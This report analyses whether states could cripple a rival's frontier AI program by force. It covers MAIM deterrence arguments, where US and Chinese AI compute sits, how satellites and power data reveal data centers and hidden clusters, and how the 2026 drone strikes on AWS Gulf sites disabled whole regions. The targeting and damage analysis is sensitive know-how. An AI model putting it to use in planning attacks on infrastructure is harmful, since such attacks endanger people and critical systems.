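# Feasibility of disabling a rival's frontier AI effort by force

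## What a frontier AI effort consists of and what disabling it would mean

A frontier AI effort is everything that a state and its companies use to build the most capable AI models: specialized chips and the data centers that house them, electric power, the plants that make new chips, software, data and people. The United States and China run the two leading efforts. In recent years, writers on strategy have begun to ask whether one state could stop or seriously delay another's effort by force. Force here means cyber attack or kinetic attack (physical attack with weapons such as missiles, bombs or drones).

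Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, proposed an early version of the idea in *Time* in 2023. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data center that broke the rules, as David Abecassis recounts in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang turned the idea into a theory of great-power relations in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states already deter each other from bidding for AI dominance because each can threaten to sabotage the other's projects, a condition they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. By August 2026, in *Superpowers and AGI*, a Washington think tank called the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was recommending an exercise to test when and how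 the United States might intervene to stop China from building human-level AI.

This report covers what an attack could achieve if a state chose to make one. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) covers the separate question of whether such a race would tempt states into war.

### The parts and how they depend on each other

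Chips start in a fab, a plant that builds circuits on silicon wafers. Advanced packaging then joins processor chips to stacks of high-bandwidth memory to make a finished AI chip. Data center operators network thousands of these chips into a training cluster, which trains one model. Compute is the capacity of such chips to do the calculations that train and run AI models. Installed compute means the chips already working in data centers, as opposed to those the fabs have yet to make.

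According to an article in Small Wars Journal, a cluster's chips have to work in coordination with storage, cooling, power distribution, firmware and the software that distributes the work. A failure in any one of these can halt the cluster but may leave it intact. Chips that lose power, for example, can usually resume work when it returns.

The effects of losing each part also appear on different timescales. A power cut stops work almost at once. A fire in a data hall destroys the chips inside it, and the operator then has to buy new ones and find somewhere to house them. Losing a fab has no immediate effect because installed chips keep working, but a shortage builds over the following months and years as expected deliveries fail to arrive.

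Researchers turn compute into models. Hendrycks and colleagues write that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data, and they cite a correlation above 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Some of that correlation probably reflects better methods, since the largest models also tend to be the newest. Methods matter to an attacker because better ones let a rival get more from the same chips. Analysts use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. A team that halves the calculation needed to train a given model doubles its effective compute, and it would still know how to do this after an attack damaged its buildings.

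An AI effort's research labor also depends partly on its hardware. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and AI systems running on those chips can do part of the research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research and development without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. An effort organized that way would keep most of its workforce in data centers, so if it lost them, it would lose research labor as well as training capacity.

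### What force can destroy and what survives as a copy

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for export controls on the grounds that chips are physical objects a government can count and track, while algorithms and data are intangible. The distinction matters just as much for an attack. A building, a chip or a machine tool in a fab exists in one place, but model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model) and training code are files that can be copied. Published methods are already available to everyone. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025) that China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. If a thief can copy the weights, the owner can too, and can store the copies far from the cluster.

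In March 2026, during the war in the Persian Gulf, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Connor Martin reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) that in September the company said it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that remained accessible. A frontier developer has more reason than these ordinary cloud customers to keep distant copies, but it also has a reason to keep few, because each additional copy gives spies another opportunity for theft.

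How quickly a rival can replace lost hardware depends on who will sell to it. Martin describes data centers as expensive and labor-intensive to build and therefore hard to replace. He expects Russia to have particular trouble replacing the American-designed chips in data centers that Ukrainian drones hit in October 2026, because Russia lacks access to cutting-edge chips.

So an attacker that destroyed every chip and none of the files would leave the defender with a trained model and a training recipe, but no way to use either until it acquired more chips. That would be a serious loss, but it would not come close to returning the defender to its position before it trained the model.

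### Interruption, setback and denial

"Disabling" an AI effort can mean three different things. The mildest is interrupting a training run. Developers save the state of a run as it proceeds, so, as Abecassis points out in the MIRI essay, they can restart from the last good version. They lose the work done since that version and the time until a cluster is available again. The sooner they notice the interference, the less work they lose. Hendrycks and colleagues think covert sabotage could pass for bad luck, because training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. Abecassis replies that developers track a model's performance so closely during training that they would plausibly notice before the run ends.

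A setback to the whole effort is larger, because the defender loses enough chips, power or production to delay its later models as well as the current one. It then has to reconstitute, which can mean either regaining the number of chips it had on the day of the attack or returning to its previous growth path, with as many chips as it would have had without the attack. The second is harder and takes longer.

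The third outcome is to stop the effort for good. Strategists distinguish delay, which makes a rival reach a goal later, from denial, which keeps the rival from ever reaching it. A single attack is unlikely to achieve denial, because copies of the weights and code survive, the engineers still know how to build a cluster, and a rich state can pay for another one. Denial would require the attacker to keep destroying what the defender rebuilds, or the defender to give up. Abecassis concludes that sabotage would probably only delay a rival.

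The usual measure is therefore delay, meaning how much later the defender reaches a given level of AI than it otherwise would. Delay can be used to compare physical attacks with cyber attacks that destroy no buildings. It is also more informative than a count of destroyed buildings, since the owner may have spare capacity elsewhere. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney counts Chinese sabotage as successful if it delays American AI development by at least six months.

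The same damage can delay different goals by different amounts. As a simplified example, suppose that a state's stock of AI chips doubles every year and that the state reaches a given level of AI once it has a given number of chips. One attack destroys half of the installed chips but leaves deliveries of new ones on schedule. Another leaves the installed chips intact but permanently halves deliveries. If the goal requires L times the stock held just before the attack, the first attack delays it by log₂(1 + 1/(2L)) years and the second by log₂(2 − 1/L) years.

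| Goal the defender was due to reach | Delay if half of installed chips are lost | Delay if half of new deliveries are lost |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the attack (L = 1) | 7 months | none |
| Two years later (L = 4) | 2 months | 10 months |
| Four years later (L = 16) | about 2 weeks | 11 months |

The figures are illustrative, not a forecast. They leave out repair, better algorithms and the option of moving surviving chips from customers to research, all of which would shorten the delays. But the pattern follows from growth in the stock of chips. When that stock is growing fast, most of the chips that a distant goal requires do not exist yet, so destroying today's chips mainly delays goals that are close. Damaging chip production mainly delays distant goals, and does nothing against a rival that already has the chips it needs.

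The goal may also be relative to the attacker's own AI. Delaney notes that the threat to a state comes from the gap between its own AI and its rival's, since no fixed threshold marks the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. A six-month delay to the American effort alone would have erased that lead, but the United States would have stayed ahead if its lead had been three years.

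### Is sabotage easy? The first exchange

MAIM depends on a factual claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that a state can sabotage a rival's AI project with "relative ease", so any state bidding for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable its project before it is finished. They describe a ladder of measures that rises from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyber attack to kinetic attack, which they think is probably unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. Such threats might coerce a government into giving up its project, but that would not show that the project was easy to sabotage.

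Their argument that the defender cannot protect itself is mostly about data centers. Those above ground, they write, cannot currently be defended against the most advanced missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and expanding it later would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage the site during the long construction. These points make a fair case that one enormous site is hard to protect, but they are much less informative about what the defender would do after losing it.

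Wildeford and Delaney discussed that gap a few weeks later. They wrote that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training to another facility. It might also use distributed training, in which chips at several distant sites train one model, or put its clusters in hardened underground sites. They doubted that an attack would be reliable but did not rule it out. In their comparison of MAIM with nuclear deterrence, the reliability of an attack gets a question mark, while several other features get a cross. They did not say how long rebuilding or moving would take.

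In the tabletop war games Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both sides carried on more slowly. He had not seen espionage, cyber attacks or even kinetic strikes halt AI development in any game, though he called the sample limited. The results of such games also tend to reflect the assumptions of their designers and players.

The reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), repeated that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and too hot to bury easily, and added that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. Hendrycks and Khoja also consider the supply chain for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. On their account, even a successful defense would slow the defender down, because fixing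 these weaknesses would take time and money it could otherwise spend on the race. They also argued that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a rival's bid for dominance and did not prevent superintelligence.

That last point brings the two sides closer than their titles suggest. If slowing a rival is enough, the rival's ability to rebuild does not defeat MAIM, and the dispute is about how long rebuilding takes and what the attacker can do in that time. Neither side had measured how long rebuilding takes. Delaney later put the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He multiplied three probabilities (70, 60 and 60 percent) that are largely judgments about whether China would feel threatened, whether it would act and whether the United States would back down, so the result does not estimate how much damage an attack would do to the chips.

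### Four questions that decide feasibility

An attacker must first find the sites. Hendrycks and colleagues expect undeclared data centers to be easy to spot in satellite images, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals have poor visibility into each other's AI development. Either way, locating a data center is easier than determining whether its chips are training the rival's frontier model.

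The attacker then has to reach its targets. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The attacker would need to hit fewer targets if a few dozen sites held most of the compute, so feasibility depends partly on how widely the defender has spread its chips.

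The attacker has to find its targets, reach them, and break them for long enough to matter. A cluster that is offline for a week has only been interrupted. Shortfalls at these three stages compound. For example, an attacker that finds 80 percent of a rival's compute, reaches 80 percent of what it found and destroys 80 percent of what it reached has destroyed about half of the total.

Finally, the attacker has to keep the defender from replacing what it lost. At this stage the chip supply matters more than the data centers, as do any spare chips the defender can reassign and any efficiency gains that let it manage with fewer. An attack can succeed completely at the first three stages and still delay the defender by only a few months if replacements are already on order.

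## Where American and Chinese AI compute is and how visible it is

Roughly seven-tenths of the world's AI compute is in the United States and about a tenth is in China. The latest estimate is in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Using customs records, the group estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 percent was in China, counting China's own chips.

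### National shares and how analysts estimate them

A few companies make most of the world's AI chips, so analysts usually start with sales to estimate computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases its world total on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. The world stock is 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

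Dividing that total between countries is harder, and the result depends on what the analyst counts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a June paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States in 2025, 14 percent in China and less than 5 percent in the European Union. China's share looks smaller by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* credits Chinese companies with just over 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent at that point, according to a separate Epoch AI calculation.

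Measured in gigawatts of electric power, China's share is around 11 percent, according to the ownership data in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. This probably differs from the other measures partly because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The largest American campus has nearly 1,200.

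Both countries also use compute outside their borders. American companies have major projects in the Gulf. According to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a May 2025 agreement there included plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That campus would be several times larger than any now running and much closer to hostile forces than Texas is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates.

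Chinese customers rent chips in data centers abroad. Epoch AI describes this as generally legal under American export controls, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions lists. Customs records assign these chips to the host country, so China's share of compute by location understates what Chinese developers can use. An attacker could reach this part of China's effort only by striking a third country. It would be easier for the United States to change the export rules.

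### How much sits in the largest campuses

In early December 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is power for computing equipment, excluding cooling. Each data center can be a campus of several buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. On its methodology page, Epoch AI estimates that the list covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

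The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips. The next largest sites by power are Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana; OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas; Meta's Prometheus in Ohio; and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta.

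These five campuses together have 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of the power on the list. If the list covers 46 percent of world compute and compute is roughly proportional to power, the five have about 13 percent of the world's compute and nearly a fifth of America's. Uncertainty about the list's coverage alone puts the world figure anywhere from 8 to 22 percent. The five campuses are therefore a substantial part of American compute, but most of it is elsewhere, which affects how many sites an attacker would have to hit.

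The biggest site does not seem to be taking a growing share of world compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, about as fast as world compute, which is growing 3.3-fold a year. Several companies have held the record in turn. Ownership has become more concentrated, though, with the five large American cloud and internet companies' share of world compute rising from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

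Growth at this pace also makes any map go out of date quickly. About half of the compute now installed was added in the past seven months. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. A month later, the estimate for Colossus 2 was 300 megawatts higher and it ranked first.

### The geography of each country's sites

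The American sites cluster where developers can get power and fiber connections, and many of the new ones are in the Midwest and South. Texas has 15 of the tracked sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

China has a state program, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", to expand data centers in its western regions. According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the program aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 EFLOPS in 2025 (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). In 2023, a year after the program began, China had 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large or hyperscale data centers.

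Most of those buildings are probably irrelevant to frontier AI. *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that more than 30 Chinese cities are developing AI centers and that the most advanced are in the largest and most prosperous cities. Many sites in western China still do general-purpose computing and storage. An attacker who relied on the western program to locate China's AI effort would waste much of the attack.

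There are exceptions in the north and west. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 5 to 6 percent of Colossus 2's total, and Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 by early 2028. *China's Secret AI Race* (2025), from the investors' news site GuruFocus, reports that developers planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in over 30 projects in Xinjiang. The United States bans the export of those chips to China, and GuruFocus did not establish how the developers would get them, so the number is better evidence of ambition than of installed compute.

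### Why the Chinese figures are less certain

Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in counts of Chinese compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. If the ownership count, which puts China's share at just over 5 percent, includes none of these chips, adding them would raise that share to between 7 and 15 percent. Most of the disagreement among published estimates falls within that range.

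The evidence for smuggling is indirect. Much of it comes from indictments and news reports, and some from mismatched trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap suggests that chips went to China but doesn't show which buildings they ended up in.

China's own AI chip production is also uncertain, but it is small enough that errors in estimating it matter less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Chinese production in 2025 was between 1 and 4 percent of American production.

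Chinese compute is also hard to see because little about it is disclosed. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds, and they left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information. Only three of the 86 sites then on the Epoch list were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. If China has around two million H100-equivalents, as the smuggling estimate implies, Horinger holds about 4 percent of them. The rest could be spread over many modest sites, or some of it could be in large campuses that outsiders have not verified. Public data cannot yet show which is true, and the difference would matter greatly to an attacker.

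Official and commercial totals do not help much, because their units are hard to compare. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, by the private intelligence firm Strider, estimates 750 EFLOPS across China's AI data centers, more than double the government's target for 2025. But a chip performs more calculations per second when the numbers are less precise, so the number of chips this represents depends on the precision used. 750 EFLOPS would be only about 380,000 H100-equivalents at the 8-bit precision that Epoch uses, but at least several times as many at the 32-bit precision of the government's target.

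### How outsiders find data centers

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and then looks for them in satellite images. Three features in combination distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling machinery on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A search for one site sometimes turns up others, as when Epoch came across Amazon and Microsoft buildings while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus.

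Construction is visible long before the chips arrive. Even free, low-resolution satellite images show land clearing and new buildings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, though the first phase at Abilene took 13 months. A rival that checks images every few weeks would normally have a year or more of warning.

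Diesel generators pollute, so an American data center developer normally needs an air-quality permit. The application can list the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. Local governments often put these documents online, which lets researchers measure American campuses but would also help a foreign military planner. Publication rules vary widely between countries.

Analysts estimate computing power from how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. They count the cooling units and fans, estimate their capacity with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, and convert the result into IT power. They then divide by the power needed per chip, including the rest of the server, to get the number of chips. They think their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Where they had another figure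 for comparison, the cooling model's predictions ranged from 77 to 118 percent of it.

Analysts sometimes make larger mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model produced an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

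Researchers disagree about how much satellite imagery can show about data centers. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's 2024 argument that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The study accepts that satellites cannot see inside buildings but defends using imagery to track construction and roughly estimate capacity. In both of its cases, Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and Colossus in Memphis, what companies had announced differed from what was visible at the site.

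The error ranges suggest that the critics were too pessimistic about power, but the critics still have a point about chips. Epoch usually infers the chip type from records of which company bought what, and those records are weakest for China. Since the chips at Horinger deliver only about 40 percent as much compute per megawatt as those at Colossus 2, guessing the wrong chip could cause a bigger error than misjudging the power.

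Governments can also draw on infrared images, electricity data (including grid data obtained by spies), whistleblowers, and customs data on key components, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024). Purchasing records can identify buyers. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists Chinese university contracts for AI servers, including one for facial recognition at Minzu University of China. Such contracts help trace chips to users, but they are far from enough to locate a frontier training cluster.

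### Whether a state could hide a large cluster

Neither country has had much reason to hide its commercial data centers. A government that expected an attack might hide some. Most research on whether it could comes from work on arms-control-style agreements, which studies how to detect cheating. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded that available methods can still detect most clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

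| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from above | Prospects of detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No noticeable cooling equipment; the cluster fits in a 12-meter container | Very poor |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building this small | Mostly good |

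Large AI clusters are easier to find than small ones, mostly because of their cooling. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in roughly 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. There are also fewer large sites to check. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An intelligence agency could examine every site above 10 megawatts. Examining every site above 0.1 megawatts would take far more work, and that count leaves out buildings that nobody has labeled as data centers.

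Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also give a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips. Public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that analysts could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

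A hidden cluster also needs electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Searching the grid for unexplained demand might reveal such a load, but some naval reactors produce that much power, so a determined state could perhaps generate it off the grid. China would find this harder with its own chips, because at Horinger's efficiency the same compute would need about 210 megawatts for the computing equipment alone.

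*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater is technically feasible under demanding conditions. The main difficulty is maintenance, since large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. Satellites would probably spot the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. Data centers in disused mines and other underground sites would be easier to maintain.

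The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that if China began a year before an AI agreement took effect, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has that much today, but the scenario is set years from now, when the world stock would be far larger. The group says its members had differing intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*.

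A state that had lost its visible clusters but kept a hidden one with 100,000 H100-equivalents could continue research and train useful models, but it probably could not keep pace with a rival whose largest campuses were still running. The hidden cluster would have about as much compute as the world's largest single site had in September 2024, and about 7 percent as much as the largest has now, according to Epoch AI's records. Better algorithms would make up part of the difference. CNAS cites research finding that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months.

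Building a large cluster also takes construction crews, equipment suppliers, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal a secret project. Scher and Thiergart consider human intelligence a highly feasible way to add confidence that no such project exists. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think satellite images and open sources work especially well when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An attacker would have no inspectors, so it would have to rely on spies and intercepted communications to settle doubts that a site visit could resolve.

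This evidence mostly supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that undeclared data centers are easy to spot, as long as they are large and nobody has gone to great lengths to disguise them. Arnold's objection about poor visibility is stronger when applied to what the computers inside them are doing.

### Seeing a building and knowing what runs in it

A data center that looks finished may not be running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey by a company that sells such monitoring. The surveyed building had 50 megawatts of planned capacity, a reported startup date of October 2025 and cooling units across its roof. Thermal images showed that all the units were cold, so the servers were not yet on.

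Heat can show that a building is in use, but not whether its chips are training a model, answering customers' requests (inference) or doing ordinary cloud work. The owner's name is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI notes, and rental arrangements for a particular site are often secret. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but the list of record-holding sites names Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. A large AI data center may not serve a frontier developer at all. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that others use much of the world's AI compute, although the share used by OpenAI and Anthropic has been rising.

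Detailed measurements of a site's electricity use can reveal more. In synchronous training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle at the same time, so the site's power draw has a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can pick up this rhythm even when an operator hides the training within declared inference work. The method still worked against many of the disguises tested. But it requires a power meter at the site, which an inspector might have under an agreement but a hostile state would have to obtain by espionage.

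An attacker that wants to interrupt a particular training run has to know which site the run is using, and possibly which buildings. It needs to know much less to cut the rival's total compute, because the defender can move chips between training and serving customers, so losing chips hurts the defender whichever way they were being used.

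## What drones and missiles do to a data center

A data center can stop working while most of its walls, servers and chips are still intact. The best-documented case is the series of Iranian strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain that began in March 2026.

### How limited damage stops a whole site

Chips are useless without power, cooling and a network. If an attack destroys the cooling but leaves 95 percent of the servers intact, the site does no useful work, because servers switch themselves off when they overheat. Partial damage disrupts training more than it disrupts most other computing. The chips training a model constantly exchange results, so when some fail, the rest usually have to wait until the operator restarts the run without the failed chips.

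Operators keep spares for ordinary breakdowns. Generators start when the grid fails, and most large sites have more cooling units than they normally need. But the spares usually stand close to the equipment they back up, so one fire can disable both.

Fire also does damage well beyond the rooms it burns. Smoke leaves a corrosive residue on circuit boards, and water from sprinklers and hoses runs into other halls. Firefighters generally want the electricity off while they work, which shuts down the undamaged halls too.

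### Outages, repairable losses and total losses

An outage leaves the hardware undamaged, and it runs again when power, cooling or the network comes back. A repairable loss means the owner has to replace electrical equipment, pipes, cabling or part of the building, but can reuse most of the chips. A total loss leaves the chips unusable.

How long the damage lasts matters as much as what kind it is. A campus loses about 4 percent of a year's computing if it is offline for two weeks, and 10 percent if it permanently loses a tenth of its chips but keeps the rest running. If every chip survives but the building is unusable for six months, it loses half. A slow repair can therefore set back a near-term goal as much as destroyed chips would.

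The owner's chances of salvaging the chips depend mainly on heat, soot, water and time. Servers from a burned hall are usually scrap. Servers that only got wet or sooty have a reasonable chance of working again if technicians dry and clean them soon, and a better chance if the power was off when the water reached them. Corrosion continues until they are cleaned, so equipment that was salvageable on the first day may be ruined after a month in a building that inspectors have declared unsafe to enter. Technicians then have to test what they recover, because one unreliable chip can hold up thousands of others in a large training run.

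Whether an operator salvages damaged servers also depends on how easily it can replace them. An American company with newer, faster chips on order might prefer to write off a damaged hall. A Chinese operator that cannot legally buy the best American chips would have more reason to clean and test every server.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers, and Amazon designs each zone to fail independently of the others in its region. The UAE region, which opened in 2022, had three zones.

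Iran struck the AWS facilities in retaliation for a joint American and Israeli military campaign (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Its Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

The first UAE zone went down at about 4:30 p.m. local time on Sunday, March 1. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a timestamped copy of Amazon's notices, shows that Amazon first described a localized power issue. A few hours later, Amazon said that "objects" had struck the data center and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off the power supply and the generators. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

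For most of a day, the region handled the outage as Amazon had intended. Applications running in more than one zone kept working. Other customers rushed to rent machines in the two remaining zones, and some had to wait or accept a different type of machine.

About 18 hours after the first strike, a second UAE zone lost power. Problems began in Bahrain within minutes, judging by *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log kept by the networking company Alkira. Amazon then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that another had struck near one in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting. The buildings, cooling and power systems would all need repairs.

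The Bahrain facility suffered only a near miss, but its zone was still impaired on March 25, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the incident log of MongoDB, a database company whose service runs on Amazon's cloud.

Bahrain then lost a second zone, and with it the whole region. Amazon dates this to April, but Alkira logged a second zone failing on March 23. That same day, Amazon confirmed to Reuters that drone activity had disrupted the region (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). MongoDB listed its Bahrain workloads as not operational on April 1, so the region may have failed in stages. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site and that Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed".

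Amazon's estimates of the recovery time lengthened as it learned more:

| Date of notice (2026) | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Several hours | Not yet affected |
| March 2 | At least a day | At least a day |
| April 30 | Several months | Several months |
| September 15 | One zone's data and resources lost; no date for full service | The region's remaining data and resources lost; next update in early 2027 |

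In a September statement reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, Amazon said it could not restore access to "resources and data" that customers had kept only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain. "Resources" here include customers' virtual machines and databases. The announcement was narrower than some headlines suggested, such as AFP's *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Amazon did not say how many servers or chips had survived. It was still replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and trying to recover what customers had kept in the other two UAE zones, including the one that had been running normally in early March.

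The changing estimates also suggest that an attacker would struggle to judge its own success. Amazon had engineers, floor plans and equipment records, and it still took more than six months to settle what it could recover. A foreign government looking at satellite images would see a hole in a roof or a burned wall, but not whether water had reached the servers two halls away, so it could easily mistake an outage for a total loss, or the reverse.

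### What customers lost

Customers who could run their software elsewhere restored service quickly. Careem, a Dubai ride and food delivery company, moved to other data centers overnight, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*. Kong, a software company, brought up a read-only version of part of its Middle East service on March 2 while it restored the rest in another region, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

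Customers with everything in one place did much worse. MongoDB warned on March 2 that databases running only in the UAE region might be completely unavailable. By April it was telling customers that they had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain and could not move, back up or restore those databases.

Amazon began urging customers to leave its Bahrain region after the first zone failed in March, and says most had left before the region became unavailable. Customers could therefore have avoided some of the eventual data loss, which they probably could not have done if both zones had failed on the first night.

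The direct cost to Amazon was modest. It waived March usage charges in both regions, which cost it an estimated $150 million. That implies the two regions brought in about 1 percent of AWS's revenue, which was $42.2 billion in the second quarter. Insurance was unlikely to cover the physical damage because policies typically exclude war, as an insurance specialist explains in Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*.

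### Why the zones failed together

Availability zones protect against local accidents such as a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* attributes the scale of the outage to the loss of two UAE zones together, which broke the standard recovery plans. Amazon built its main storage service, S3, to survive the total loss of one zone, and it kept working normally after the first strike. When the second zone failed, customers had trouble storing and retrieving data.

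The case for having several zones rests on multiplying small probabilities. If each of three zones is out of action 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the probability that all three are down together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

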